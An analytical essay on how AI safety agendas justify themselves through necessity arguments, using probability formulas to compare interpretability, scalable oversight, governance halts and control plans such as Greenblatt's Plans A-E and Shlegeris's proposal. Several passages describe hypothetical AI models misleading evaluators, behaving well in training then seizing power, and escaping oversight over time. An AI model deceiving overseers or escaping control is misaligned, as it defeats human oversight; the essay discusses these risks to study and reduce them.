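# Necessity arguments and the probability of success in AI safety research agendas

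## What a necessity argument shows and what it leaves open

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People in the field organise this work into programmes called agendas, which compete for researchers, money and political attention. Supporters often defend an agenda by arguing that advanced AI cannot go well without it. When OpenAI started a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, it gave its reason in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023): "We need new scientific and technical breakthroughs."

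If OpenAI was right, nobody will be able to control such systems without new breakthroughs. That leaves open whether the breakthroughs will arrive in time, and whether control would be enough for things to go well. In a necessity argument like this one, the author claims that success is impossible, or nearly so, without some condition X, and that the agenda deserves support because it pursues X. How far the argument justifies that support depends on probabilities that it does not include.

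### Success and the agendas that pursue it

Success, or S, means that the AI transition passes without a catastrophe such as AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) uses a wider term, loss of control, which also covers cases where people cede control passively and have no clear way to regain it. Most research measures something much narrower than either. According to the same document, much alignment work in practice aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A model could behave as intended in a world that still goes badly.

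Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Developers train modern AI models instead of programming them line by line, so even they cannot tell from a model's billions of numbers why it made a given choice. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) makes a strict necessity argument for this agenda, calling internal transparency "not optional but a basic requirement" for building aligned systems.

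Scalable oversight is the use of weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise stronger AI systems, for instance by having AI models help people evaluate other models' work. OpenAI's case for it started from the fact that current training methods rely on people judging what a model does. People will not be able to do that reliably for a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

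A governance plan proposes laws, treaties or company rules to change how companies and states develop AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. MIRI's researchers made the necessity argument earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They compared several possible futures, including one with light regulation much like today's and one where countries sabotage each other's AI projects, and judged that all except a coordinated halt appear to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

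### Necessary for what?

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door that can be opened only with the key or by force. If the door is open and undamaged, somebody used the key. But turning the key may not be enough to open the door, because there may also be a bolt on the inside.

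A condition can also be necessary for one plan without being necessary for success. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work. That plan required a scalable training method, a way to validate the resulting model, and a way to stress-test the whole pipeline. These are necessary for success only if no plan could work without them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie used the term "INUS condition" for a necessary part of one sufficient set of conditions when other sets would also be sufficient. Many of the conditions that safety researchers call necessary may be INUS conditions.

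Sengupta and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. They call transparency a requirement for aligned systems, which leads to S only with the further premise that success requires aligned systems. Many researchers would accept that premise, but it has its own probability.

### The formula and the upper limit

Write P(X) for the chance of achieving X: the probability that a given effort brings X about by a given date. The full notation would be P(X | effort), since the number changes with the effort. Write P(S | X) for the chance of success given X. This is a conditional probability, the probability of S counting only the possible futures in which X holds. P(S | not X) is likewise the chance of success without X. Every future either contains X or does not, so the overall chance of success is a weighted average:

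P(S) = P(S | X) × P(X) + P(S | not X) × P(not X)

A strict necessity argument sets P(S | not X) to zero. The term for futures without X then drops out of the sum, leaving P(S) = P(S | X) × P(X). Since P(S | X) is at most 1, P(S) is at most P(X).

Strict necessity implies little about the odds of success beyond this upper limit. If interpretability is strictly necessary and has a 20% chance of maturing in time, the chance of success is at most 20%, and only work that improves the prospects of interpretability can raise that limit. There is no lower limit, because P(S | X) could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(S) could be anything from 0 to 20%.

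Each additional necessary condition lowers the upper limit on P(S) or leaves it unchanged. OpenAI wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new institutions for governance as well as a technical solution. If both are strictly necessary, P(S) can be no higher than the probability that both come about, which is 25% if each has a 50% chance and the two are independent.

Many authors do not set P(S | not X) at exactly zero. In the *Summary* of its draft agreement, MIRI claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", which allows for other outcomes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic than MIRI. In *Success without dignity*, he gave humanity a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the research fields devoted to the problem hardly grew.

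Even a small P(S | not X) can account for much of P(S), because the formula multiplies it by P(not X), which is large when X is unlikely. For example, if P(X) = 0.10, P(S | X) = 0.40 and P(S | not X) = 0.05, achieving X makes success eight times as likely. But futures with X contribute 0.040 to P(S), and futures without X contribute 0.045. Rounding "nearly impossible without X" down to "impossible" therefore omits more than half of P(S), the part from futures where the agenda failed.

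### The two missing numbers

A necessity argument does not establish how likely X is to be achieved or how likely success is given X. Doubts about these two probabilities are quite different, and both appear in the comments on interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. One commenter was mainly concerned about tractability and thought interpretability would plausibly help if researchers could overcome that problem. Another worried that interpretability could succeed wildly while the rest of alignment stayed unsolved, still leaving a dangerously misaligned system.

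Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come closer than most advocates to stating the chance of achieving X. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. He also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. P(X) therefore needs a date, because a high chance of achieving X by 2035 is of limited use if X is needed in 2027. Amodei also addressed the chance of success given X. He imagined that researchers had identified every concept and circuit in a model, asked "So what?", and conceded that a gap remains between theory and practical value. He described work meant to narrow the gap but did not estimate the probability of closing it.

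In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues against both the chance of achieving alignment and the chance of success given alignment. For the first, Großmann cites results from computer science showing that verifying non-trivial properties of sufficiently expressive programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. For the second, Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still cause harm collectively, through competition and through feedback between machines, people and institutions.

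Neither objection gives a probability. The theorems concern the worst case, and Großmann grants that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, so they count against a general guarantee but do not show that P(X) is zero. The societal harms in question go well beyond takeover, so one could agree that alignment would leave many of them in place and still think that it makes takeover unlikely.

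Both P(X) and P(S | X) depend on how an author defines X, and changing the definition can shift the doubt from one to the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight research as the design of protocols that let a weaker system "reliably supervise a stronger system". Supervision that meets the "reliably" condition is hard to achieve and would make S much more likely, while supervision without that condition may exist already and have little effect on the probability of S. Anthropic's stated target for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", raises the same issue, because its difficulty and value depend on whether deception is among the problems that the tools miss. An advocate who estimates P(X) for a modest version of X and P(S | X) for an ambitious one will get a product that is too high.

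P(S | X), the chance of success given X, is probably harder to estimate than P(X). For P(X), a forecaster can start from a base rate, meaning how often similar efforts have succeeded. Over many such forecasts, others can check the forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The AI transition happens once, so P(S | X) has no comparable record. *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that researchers also disagree widely on how much experiments with weaker systems can show about whether a strategy will work on more capable ones. The post proposes that the field try to agree on whether an agenda would contribute meaningfully if it succeeded, and treats the likelihood of its succeeding as a separate matter.

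### When the unnecessary agenda adds more

Strict necessity is a much stronger claim than "X helps", which means only that P(S | X) is greater than P(S | not X). Amodei makes both claims in his essay. He writes that addressing alignment risks "will" require seeing inside models much more clearly than is possible today, and later that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes a good outcome more likely. The stronger claim does not necessarily make the better case for funding.

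The gain that matters to a funder is the rise in the overall probability of success from an extra unit of effort. The following example compares an agenda that pursues a strictly necessary condition X with one that pursues a merely helpful condition Y. It uses invented numbers and assumes for now that both agendas cost the same to fund.

| | X (necessary) | Y (helpful) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of achieving it | 0.20 | 0.30 |
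| Chance of success given it | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Chance of success without it | 0 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chance of achieving it with funding | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Overall chance of success with funding | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gain | 2 points | 4 points |

For X, the overall chance before funding is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. For Y it is 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.05, which is also 0.08. Funding Y then adds twice as much as funding X. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

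gain = rise in P(X) × [P(S | X) − P(S | not X)]

Achieving X raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and achieving Y raises it by 10. But funding raises the chance of achieving X by only 5 points, compared with 40 for Y, so it adds 2 points to the chance of success if spent on X and 4 if spent on Y. To match Y, funding would have to raise the chance of achieving X from 20% to 30%. The necessity of X means only that P(S | not X) is zero, and doesn't determine P(S | X) or how much funding raises the chance of achieving X.

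Y can be the better agenda to fund even if it is useless without X. Suppose X and Y come about independently, and that the chance of success is 0.75 with both, 0.25 with X alone and zero without X. These assumptions reproduce every figure in the table, where Y is the better agenda to fund even though it helps only if X also comes about. Funding both agendas raises the chance of success to 0.15, a gain of 7 percentage points. This exceeds the 6 points from adding the separate gains, because each agenda is worth more once the other has improved. The ranking can therefore change as agendas are funded. If funding could raise P(X) by another 5 points after Y had been funded, the chance of success would rise by 3 points instead of 2.

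This assumes that P(S | X) stays the same when funding changes P(X), which may not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "reason why" from a "reason for thinking" with the example of Lambert, who tends to be present at good seminars. Lambert's contributions may make the seminars good, or Lambert may just be good at choosing them, in which case bringing Lambert to a dull seminar would not improve it. An international slowdown could be like either case. If governments sign a treaty because they already take the risk seriously, part of the high chance of success given a treaty comes from that seriousness. A campaign that got indifferent governments to sign the same treaty would then raise the chance of success by less than the formula implies.

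## The view that necessity is reason enough to act

Some supporters of safety agendas think they do not need to know their agenda's chance of success. They argue that if failure is the default and only their agenda can prevent it, people should work on it whatever its chances. The best-known versions of this view come from people who expect failure.

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The title was a joke, but he was serious when he wrote that humanity's position was so bad that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", by which he meant a small number that rounds to zero. Few people find such a small gain motivating, so he suggested that they try to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival.

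The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, and so does a project that raises it from 33% to 50%. Someone who thinks the chance of survival is very low can still see progress in log odds when the percentage barely changes.

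Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but wanted a different name for it. The phrase "playing to your outs" comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's outs are the cards left in the deck that could still win the game. If two of the forty remaining cards are outs, the player should make the moves that win if the next card is one of those two, even though the chance is only one in twenty, because cautious play would only delay the loss. Ladish added that the real world is much more complex than a card game, and that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time searching for them.

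### When the chance of achieving X can be ignored

Proponents of this view argue that failure is the default and only X can prevent it. Effort therefore makes a difference only in worlds where X is achievable, so people should plan for those worlds. They also argue that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success justifies the work, that the field is too young for anyone to estimate the odds, and that a low estimate might discourage the people who could make X happen.

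The step from necessity to planning is sound for some choices. Let A be the claim that X is achievable in time. Then

gain = P(A) × (gain if A is true) + P(not A) × 0

An interpretability researcher choosing between two methods can ignore P(A), because it multiplies the value of both. If interpretability is impossible, the choice between them doesn't matter. But P(A) matters if the alternative is to work on something other than X. It also matters if the work does harm in worlds where A is false, because the last term is then negative instead of zero.

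### Choosing between two necessary conditions

Suppose interpretability and an international slowdown are both strictly necessary and come about independently. Their probabilities multiply, so a grant raises the overall chance of success most where it raises one of them by the largest proportion. Say interpretability has a 40% chance of coming about and a slowdown has a 10% chance, and the same grant would raise either by 5 percentage points. Spending it on interpretability would raise the overall chance of success by an eighth, while spending it on a slowdown would raise it by half. If the grant would raise the chance of a slowdown only from 10% to 11%, interpretability becomes the better choice. Both conditions are necessary in each case, so their necessity doesn't determine which one to fund.

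Ladish expects any viable plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. That is reasonable, but the value of the work depends on the others. If a plan has four independent necessary conditions, each with a 30% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is about 0.8%. Raising one of them to 40% raises the total to about 1.1%. A researcher who takes the other three for granted would overestimate the gain as 10 percentage points, when it is less than a third of a point.

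A commenter on Ladish's post doubted that the approach would scale, imagining a hundred people without shared leadership who each pursue their own out and often work against each other. Advocates of different agendas are in much the same position. Amodei can say that AI companies must be able to see inside their models, while MIRI can say that governments must halt the race. Even if both are right, a funder with one grant to make would still not know which agenda to support.

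### Is failure the default?

The argument depends most on its first premise. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can, which recent progress seems to have brought within reach. Yudkowsky expects disaster from there largely because he thinks there would be no second chances. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and has written that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But scientists normally learn what works through failed attempts, and he thinks the first failure with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone. He also thinks time is limited, because other developers would soon catch up with the leader and one of them would build something lethal.

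Holden Karnofsky rejects the premise. He distinguishes a plan from a playbook. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because the company will not exist unless they hit several targets. Karnofsky does not think avoiding AI takeover is like that, so he prefers a playbook, a set of plays that each improve the odds. His four are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. He favours plays that help a little if they go a little well, and that help even if people neglect the others. A voluntary safety standard with plenty of loopholes could still push companies to move more carefully, for example, and a small number of very good security specialists could make it much harder for a state to steal a powerful model. (He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president, which bears on the play about a careful company.)

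In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky defined a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover as more than about 10%. He argued that takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof lies with those who call it nearly certain. He also described how luck might be enough to avoid it. The first AI systems of roughly human level might be easy to align, and if they came to outnumber the dangerous ones, they could help with safety research and monitoring. He granted that many readers would find this vague and wishful.

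Karnofsky considered three common arguments that his picture is hopeless: AI could become far more capable than its supervisors very quickly, human-level ability might come with ambitious misaligned aims, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. This supports his picture less than it seems to, because if the three were independent, each 50% likely to be right and each fatal on its own, the chance that all were wrong would be 12.5%, only just above his 10%. He was also encouraged that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would change, and developers have since made it a major part of training.

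Even so, the belief that failure is nearly certain is a minority view. In a 2021 survey, five MIRI researchers put the chance that misaligned AI would cost humanity most of the value of its future at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave a good future roughly a one in three chance. The "Death with Dignity" post also prompted the essay *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, which reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier confident beliefs about technology and concluded that most had turned out wrong or looked overconfident. This is a reason to give his opinions less weight, but it doesn't rebut his argument about second chances.

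Even a little doubt about the premise can change which worlds a pessimist should plan for. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1%, and gives the other 10% to a view on which it is 30%. Suppose also that a project would double the odds of survival on either view. The project would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points if the pessimistic view is right, and by about 16 if the other view is right. After weighting by 90% and 10%, about 95% of the expected gain comes from the case where the pessimist is mistaken. Someone who plans for the worlds where effort matters should therefore plan mostly for worlds where failure is not the default. A commenter on Ladish's post made a related point about card games, that if one of your outs (ways you could still win) is for the next few turns to go better than you fear, ordinary good play will nearly always beat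 playing for a particular card.

### Yudkowsky's warning about convenient worlds

Yudkowsky might object that this invites people to believe in whatever world suits them, which he wrote his post to prevent. To him, dying with dignity includes "going on mentally living in the world you think is reality". He described people who adopt a hopeful assumption, reasoning that everyone is dead anyway if it is false, and then work as though it were true. He agreed that survival would probably require a surprise that broke his pessimistic model. But he thought any particular surprise was much less likely than at least one surprise of some kind, and that people who had bet on one would be badly placed to exploit a different one.

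The warning matters most when a plan rests on several assumptions. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalled Yudkowsky once saying that you can make such an assumption "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea. A researcher might assume that superintelligence is at least ten years away, that models will keep reasoning in readable English, and that the leading company will accept long delays for safety. If each has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, all three hold in only 0.8% of futures, and a plan that needs all three is useless in the rest.

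The pessimist in the earlier example can avoid this charge by weighting the hopeful case at 10% instead of assuming it is true. Ladish offers a different defence by distinguishing "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. A plan can ignore futures without X and lose nothing only if X is strictly necessary, because otherwise it loses the chance of succeeding without X.

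People often can't easily tell which kind of assumption they have made. Magic players know what is in their decks, but as one critic of Ladish's post insisted, nobody knows all of humanity's outs, the remaining ways it could win. People rarely decide to assume that no one on Earth will find another approach; they just never ask whether someone might. A drastic scheme can then look rational because it seems to be the only one left. Suppose a scheme would add 10 percentage points to the chance of survival in the 2% of worlds where its assumptions hold, and subtract 1 point in all the others by discrediting or disrupting other people's work. On average, it would lower the chance by about 0.8 points.

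Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that the shortage of people trying to make good plans is a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. The critic answered that causing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so relatively few people adopting dangerous plans would be enough to outweigh the good. Neither had figures for how readers would respond.

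### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Some people answer doubts about the odds of success by pointing to the stakes. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post criticizing what it calls "the nontrivial probability gambit", quotes a defender who thinks a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to justify acting. It also quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who goes much further. He supposes there is a 0.01% chance that an estimate of 10^52 possible happy future people is right, which gives 10^48 people in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then be worth 10^28 lives.

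The obvious objection is that such arithmetic can justify anything. A campaign to speed up AI and a campaign to stop it could each claim to lower the risk by one part in 10^20, and no evidence could show which was right. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined stranger who demands money in return for an astronomical reward that the victim cannot quite rule out. He has argued against multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts when judging large projects, because if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a larger chance of an equally huge effect.

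Defenders of safety work usually reply that the chances they claim are not tiny. This is fair as a claim about the danger, since many people who have studied AI risk put it at several percent or more. But a large risk does not imply that a given agenda would reduce it by much. The reply works better for a whole field than for one person. If a thousand researchers together raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point, each contributes a thousandth of a point on average, but contributing a tiny share to a project with a real chance of working is very different from Pascal's mugging.

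But this reply requires someone to believe that the work could add that percentage point, which is harder if they are more certain that failure is the default. A project that doubles a 0.1% chance of survival adds a tenth of a percentage point. If the chance is one in a million, doubling it adds too little for the reply to work. Yudkowsky's "0%" left readers unsure how low his actual estimate was. A colleague at MIRI said that one in a billion would be far too low, and that even one in 100,000 was a lot lower than their own estimate.

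It can still be right to choose an option that will probably fail, as *On expected utility, part 2* argues. A commenter there compared saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. In a real emergency, the commenter might save the one, because it would be hard to be sure that the chance was really 1%. Given time to establish that it was, the commenter would take the gamble, which saves ten lives on average. If the true chance were 0.05%, the gamble would save half a life on average and be the worse choice. The case for acting on a small chance therefore depends heavily on the size of that chance, so it is a poor basis for claiming that the odds do not matter.

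The problem is worse when the action has downsides. A commenter on Ladish's post observed that a drastic step might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but might not be if the improvement were 0.02%. A player whose only goal is to win would take the step in both cases.

### Odds that the field cannot or should not give

MIRI itself has used the "too young" defence. A member answering a question about *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that its next projects would be unlike anything it had tried, so outsiders had no analogies to help evaluate them. But in the same reply, the member cited MIRI's recent book as a little evidence of how well it could do unfamiliar things, because it had never published and publicised a book like that before. Rough evidence like this can support a wide range for a project's chance of success, which is often enough to choose between two projects.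 Anyone who funds one agenda over another has already judged which will achieve more.

The worry about discouragement has some anecdotal support. Ladish said he had talked to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans, but he did not know how large the effect was in general. But at least two commenters on the "Death with Dignity" post wrote that it had convinced them to work on alignment or reorganise their lives.

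Keeping a low estimate private can also discourage people. When Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on large AI training runs in 2023, he thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one. He had assumed that the idea had no popular support, but he conceded that he might have been wrong after friends told him that people outside the technology industry were more open to it. If he had acted on his estimate without telling anyone, nobody could have corrected him.

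### What would change a holder's mind

People who hold this view sometimes change their estimates. In 2014, Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, reportedly put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. According to a colleague, his estimate of humanity's chances reached double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico where important people in the field seemed cooperative and well informed. It fell again when the political situation worsened and he concluded that those people understood less than he had thought.

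Technical evidence is less able to weaken the premise that failure is the default. Yudkowsky expects many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence not to arise in weaker systems, so good behaviour by today's models would not reassure him much. He accepts that researchers who foresaw such a problem could try to produce it early, in the laboratory. If they repeatedly predicted a problem, produced it, fixed it, and found that the fix still worked in much stronger models, the premise would become harder to defend. Fixes that repeatedly stopped working as models improved would instead be evidence against Karnofsky's view.

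Someone who holds this view should stop claiming that X is necessary if another approach starts to look workable, and should stop planning around X if it clearly won't arrive in time. High stakes can keep them from doing either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a person who sets out when young to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As evidence mounts against the project, the person refuses to give up on the grounds that the stakes are too high for pessimism. Failed experiments wouldn't make a time machine any less valuable, so they will change this person's mind only if the person also considers the chance of success.

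## The view that strategies should state their odds

Other researchers estimate the chance of success and use it to choose between strategies. The plan that would be safest if adopted may not be the best one to work on, because governments and companies may never adopt it. Comparing plans therefore requires estimating both how likely the world is to adopt each one and how well each would work.

### Odds for each level of political will

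Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made such a comparison in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He sorted possible futures by political will, roughly how much governments and AI companies would give up to reduce the risk. More political will gives developers more lead time, which they can use for safety work before they have to move on to more powerful systems.

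| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled increase in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, then a quick handoff of the work to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unconcerned | Limited computing power, spent on extracting research from AI and preparing a handoff |
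| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Although he rates Plan A as by far the safest, he thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D. His Plan A is different from the slowdown proposal of the same name by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which Astral Codex Ten presented in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

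The value of preparing for a plan depends on how likely the world is to follow it. If Plan A has a 10% chance, technical work that helps only under Plan A can lower the overall risk by at most 0.7 percentage points, even if it eliminates the 7% risk under that plan. If Plan D has a 40% chance and better preparation would cut the risk under it by 5 points, that preparation would lower the overall risk by 2 points. (Apart from the 7%, these numbers are invented.) Plans C and D also depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies, who can act without waiting for a treaty.

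Another option is to campaign for more political will. By Greenblatt's estimates, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk by 0.68 percentage points, so a campaign would have to shift about three points to match the work on Plan D. Someone who thinks public opinion can change quickly could accept all of Greenblatt's risk estimates and still prioritize Plan A. But the 0.68 figure may be too high if part of Plan A's safety comes from the caution that would lead governments to cooperate.

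### A risk that had come to seem low

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris had earlier given odds for a single plan. In a talk in early 2023, he imagined a company about to build AI powerful enough to transform the economy. A less careful developer may cause a catastrophe if the company holds back, but the company's own models may take over if it deploys them.

Shlegeris's plan was to train the model in the usual way, by rewarding outputs that evaluators like, with two additions. AI systems would help the evaluators, because a model that knows things its evaluators don't can earn good ratings by misleading them. Developers would also stage situations in which the model appeared to have a real chance of seizing power. Without such tests, a model might behave well throughout training and then turn on people once they gave it power.

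When he published the talk, Shlegeris added that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, the chance of takeover would be something like 10–20%. He also wrote that his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". The 10–20% figure had come to feel low because his own estimate had once been much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who works on safety standards for AI companies, helped him see that this was a totally unacceptable risk for a company to impose on the world.

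Whether the plan is good depends on the alternative. Shlegeris came to think that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for a risk of about 1%, for instance by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. But he still expected developers to do something riskier than his plan, so he thought it was worth working to get them to at least match it. A reader who knew only that he recommended this work could easily miss how bad he thought the plan was.

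### Adding up the ways to survive

Shlegeris judged his plan as a whole, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne build their estimate from parts in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. If neither happens, humanity can survive through alignment, where the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

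Any one of these is enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of that, which they call P(doom), is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

Cappelen and colleagues work through the calculation for several imagined people. Each story's percentage is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

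| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four stories a 5% to 25% chance, and report a P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

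They conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident. Someone equally confident in all four stories would have to give each a little over 68% to get P(doom) below 1%. This is more demanding than it may sound, because the 68% for oversight has to hold in a world where alignment has already failed and the overseers face powerful systems whose goals conflict with theirs.

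Doom in this sense includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. Unlike AI takeover, it excludes a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. It also covers a few thousand years, and oversight looks much less promising over such a long period. If a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of escaping oversight each year, the chance of an escape is about 2% over twenty years and 63% over a thousand.

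The four stories also have success built into their definitions. Oversight counts as having happened only if people stop every system that would destroy humanity, so P(S | X) is close to 1 and nearly all the uncertainty is in P(X). A fairly good monitoring tool would make oversight more likely, but the method doesn't estimate by how much, so a funder can't use it alone to decide which agenda to support.

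Stating odds can show that people who disagree about them should pursue different strategies. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Someone who thinks a ban is the most likely route to survival might therefore prepare to use an accident to push for a ban, while someone with more hope in oversight would concentrate on preventing accidents. Cappelen and colleagues grant that any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban, in which case preventing it is clearly better.

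### Odds that fell

In *The Plan* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as how to tell what goals a physical system has, and then to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this plan better than "a 50/50 chance of working in time." He based these odds on a median forecast of 10 to 15 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what people can.

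A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he explained where the number came from. His gut feeling was that the plan would take about eight years, three for the core theory and five for getting it to work in practice. He had then allowed for nasty surprises and for people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. Progress so far had matched the eight-year estimate, so he had become slightly more optimistic. But theory had gone faster than expected and practice slower, which he called a potential warning that the theory was losing touch with reality.

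Wentworth's odds also depended on other people. He expected the alignment field to acquire a shared set of questions and tools within about five years, after which progress would speed up. By *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he had largely given up on this and put the probability of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He and his colleague David had also spent three or four months building an image editor to test their theory and learned little from it. They estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to be on track, which he thought difficult but plausible.

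Wentworth's 2021 figure was the chance that his plan would work in time, while his 2024 figure was the chance of a good outcome, which could also come about in other ways. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, for example, he recalled giving roughly a 10% chance that ordinary training would be enough, with developers fixing problems as they appeared. His odds for the plan had therefore presumably fallen further than the two figures suggest. *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives no new odds. It describes the search for the next theoretical advance as "wide open", and one commenter told Wentworth that he did not seem to be making much progress given how close he had said he was.

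Wentworth had given the reasons for his optimism, so readers could see why he became less optimistic. If he had argued only that understanding agency was necessary, the field's failure to converge would have given him no reason to revise anything.

In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he had himself criticised plans written for a "we" that will not in fact follow them. He argued that planners should count as choices only what they can do alone, and otherwise rely on what other people will predictably do. His mistake in 2021 mostly concerned what other people would do. Greenblatt's scheme makes this kind of mistake easier to catch, because it gives separate odds for each level of cooperation.

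### MIRI's ranking without numbers

In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, while continuing to fund some research. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explained that it had changed strategy because it thought the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction (MIRI, 2024). MIRI did not give a numerical probability.

This was a low estimate for the whole field. Some years earlier, in December 2020, Nate Soares had written that MIRI's own main research programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for better plans. The low odds for its own research therefore explain why MIRI wanted a new strategy, but not why it chose policy.

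MIRI chose policy work because the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise described it as more hopeful about international agreements only "relatively speaking".

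In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart objected that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She also expected more from influencing AI companies' decisions than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

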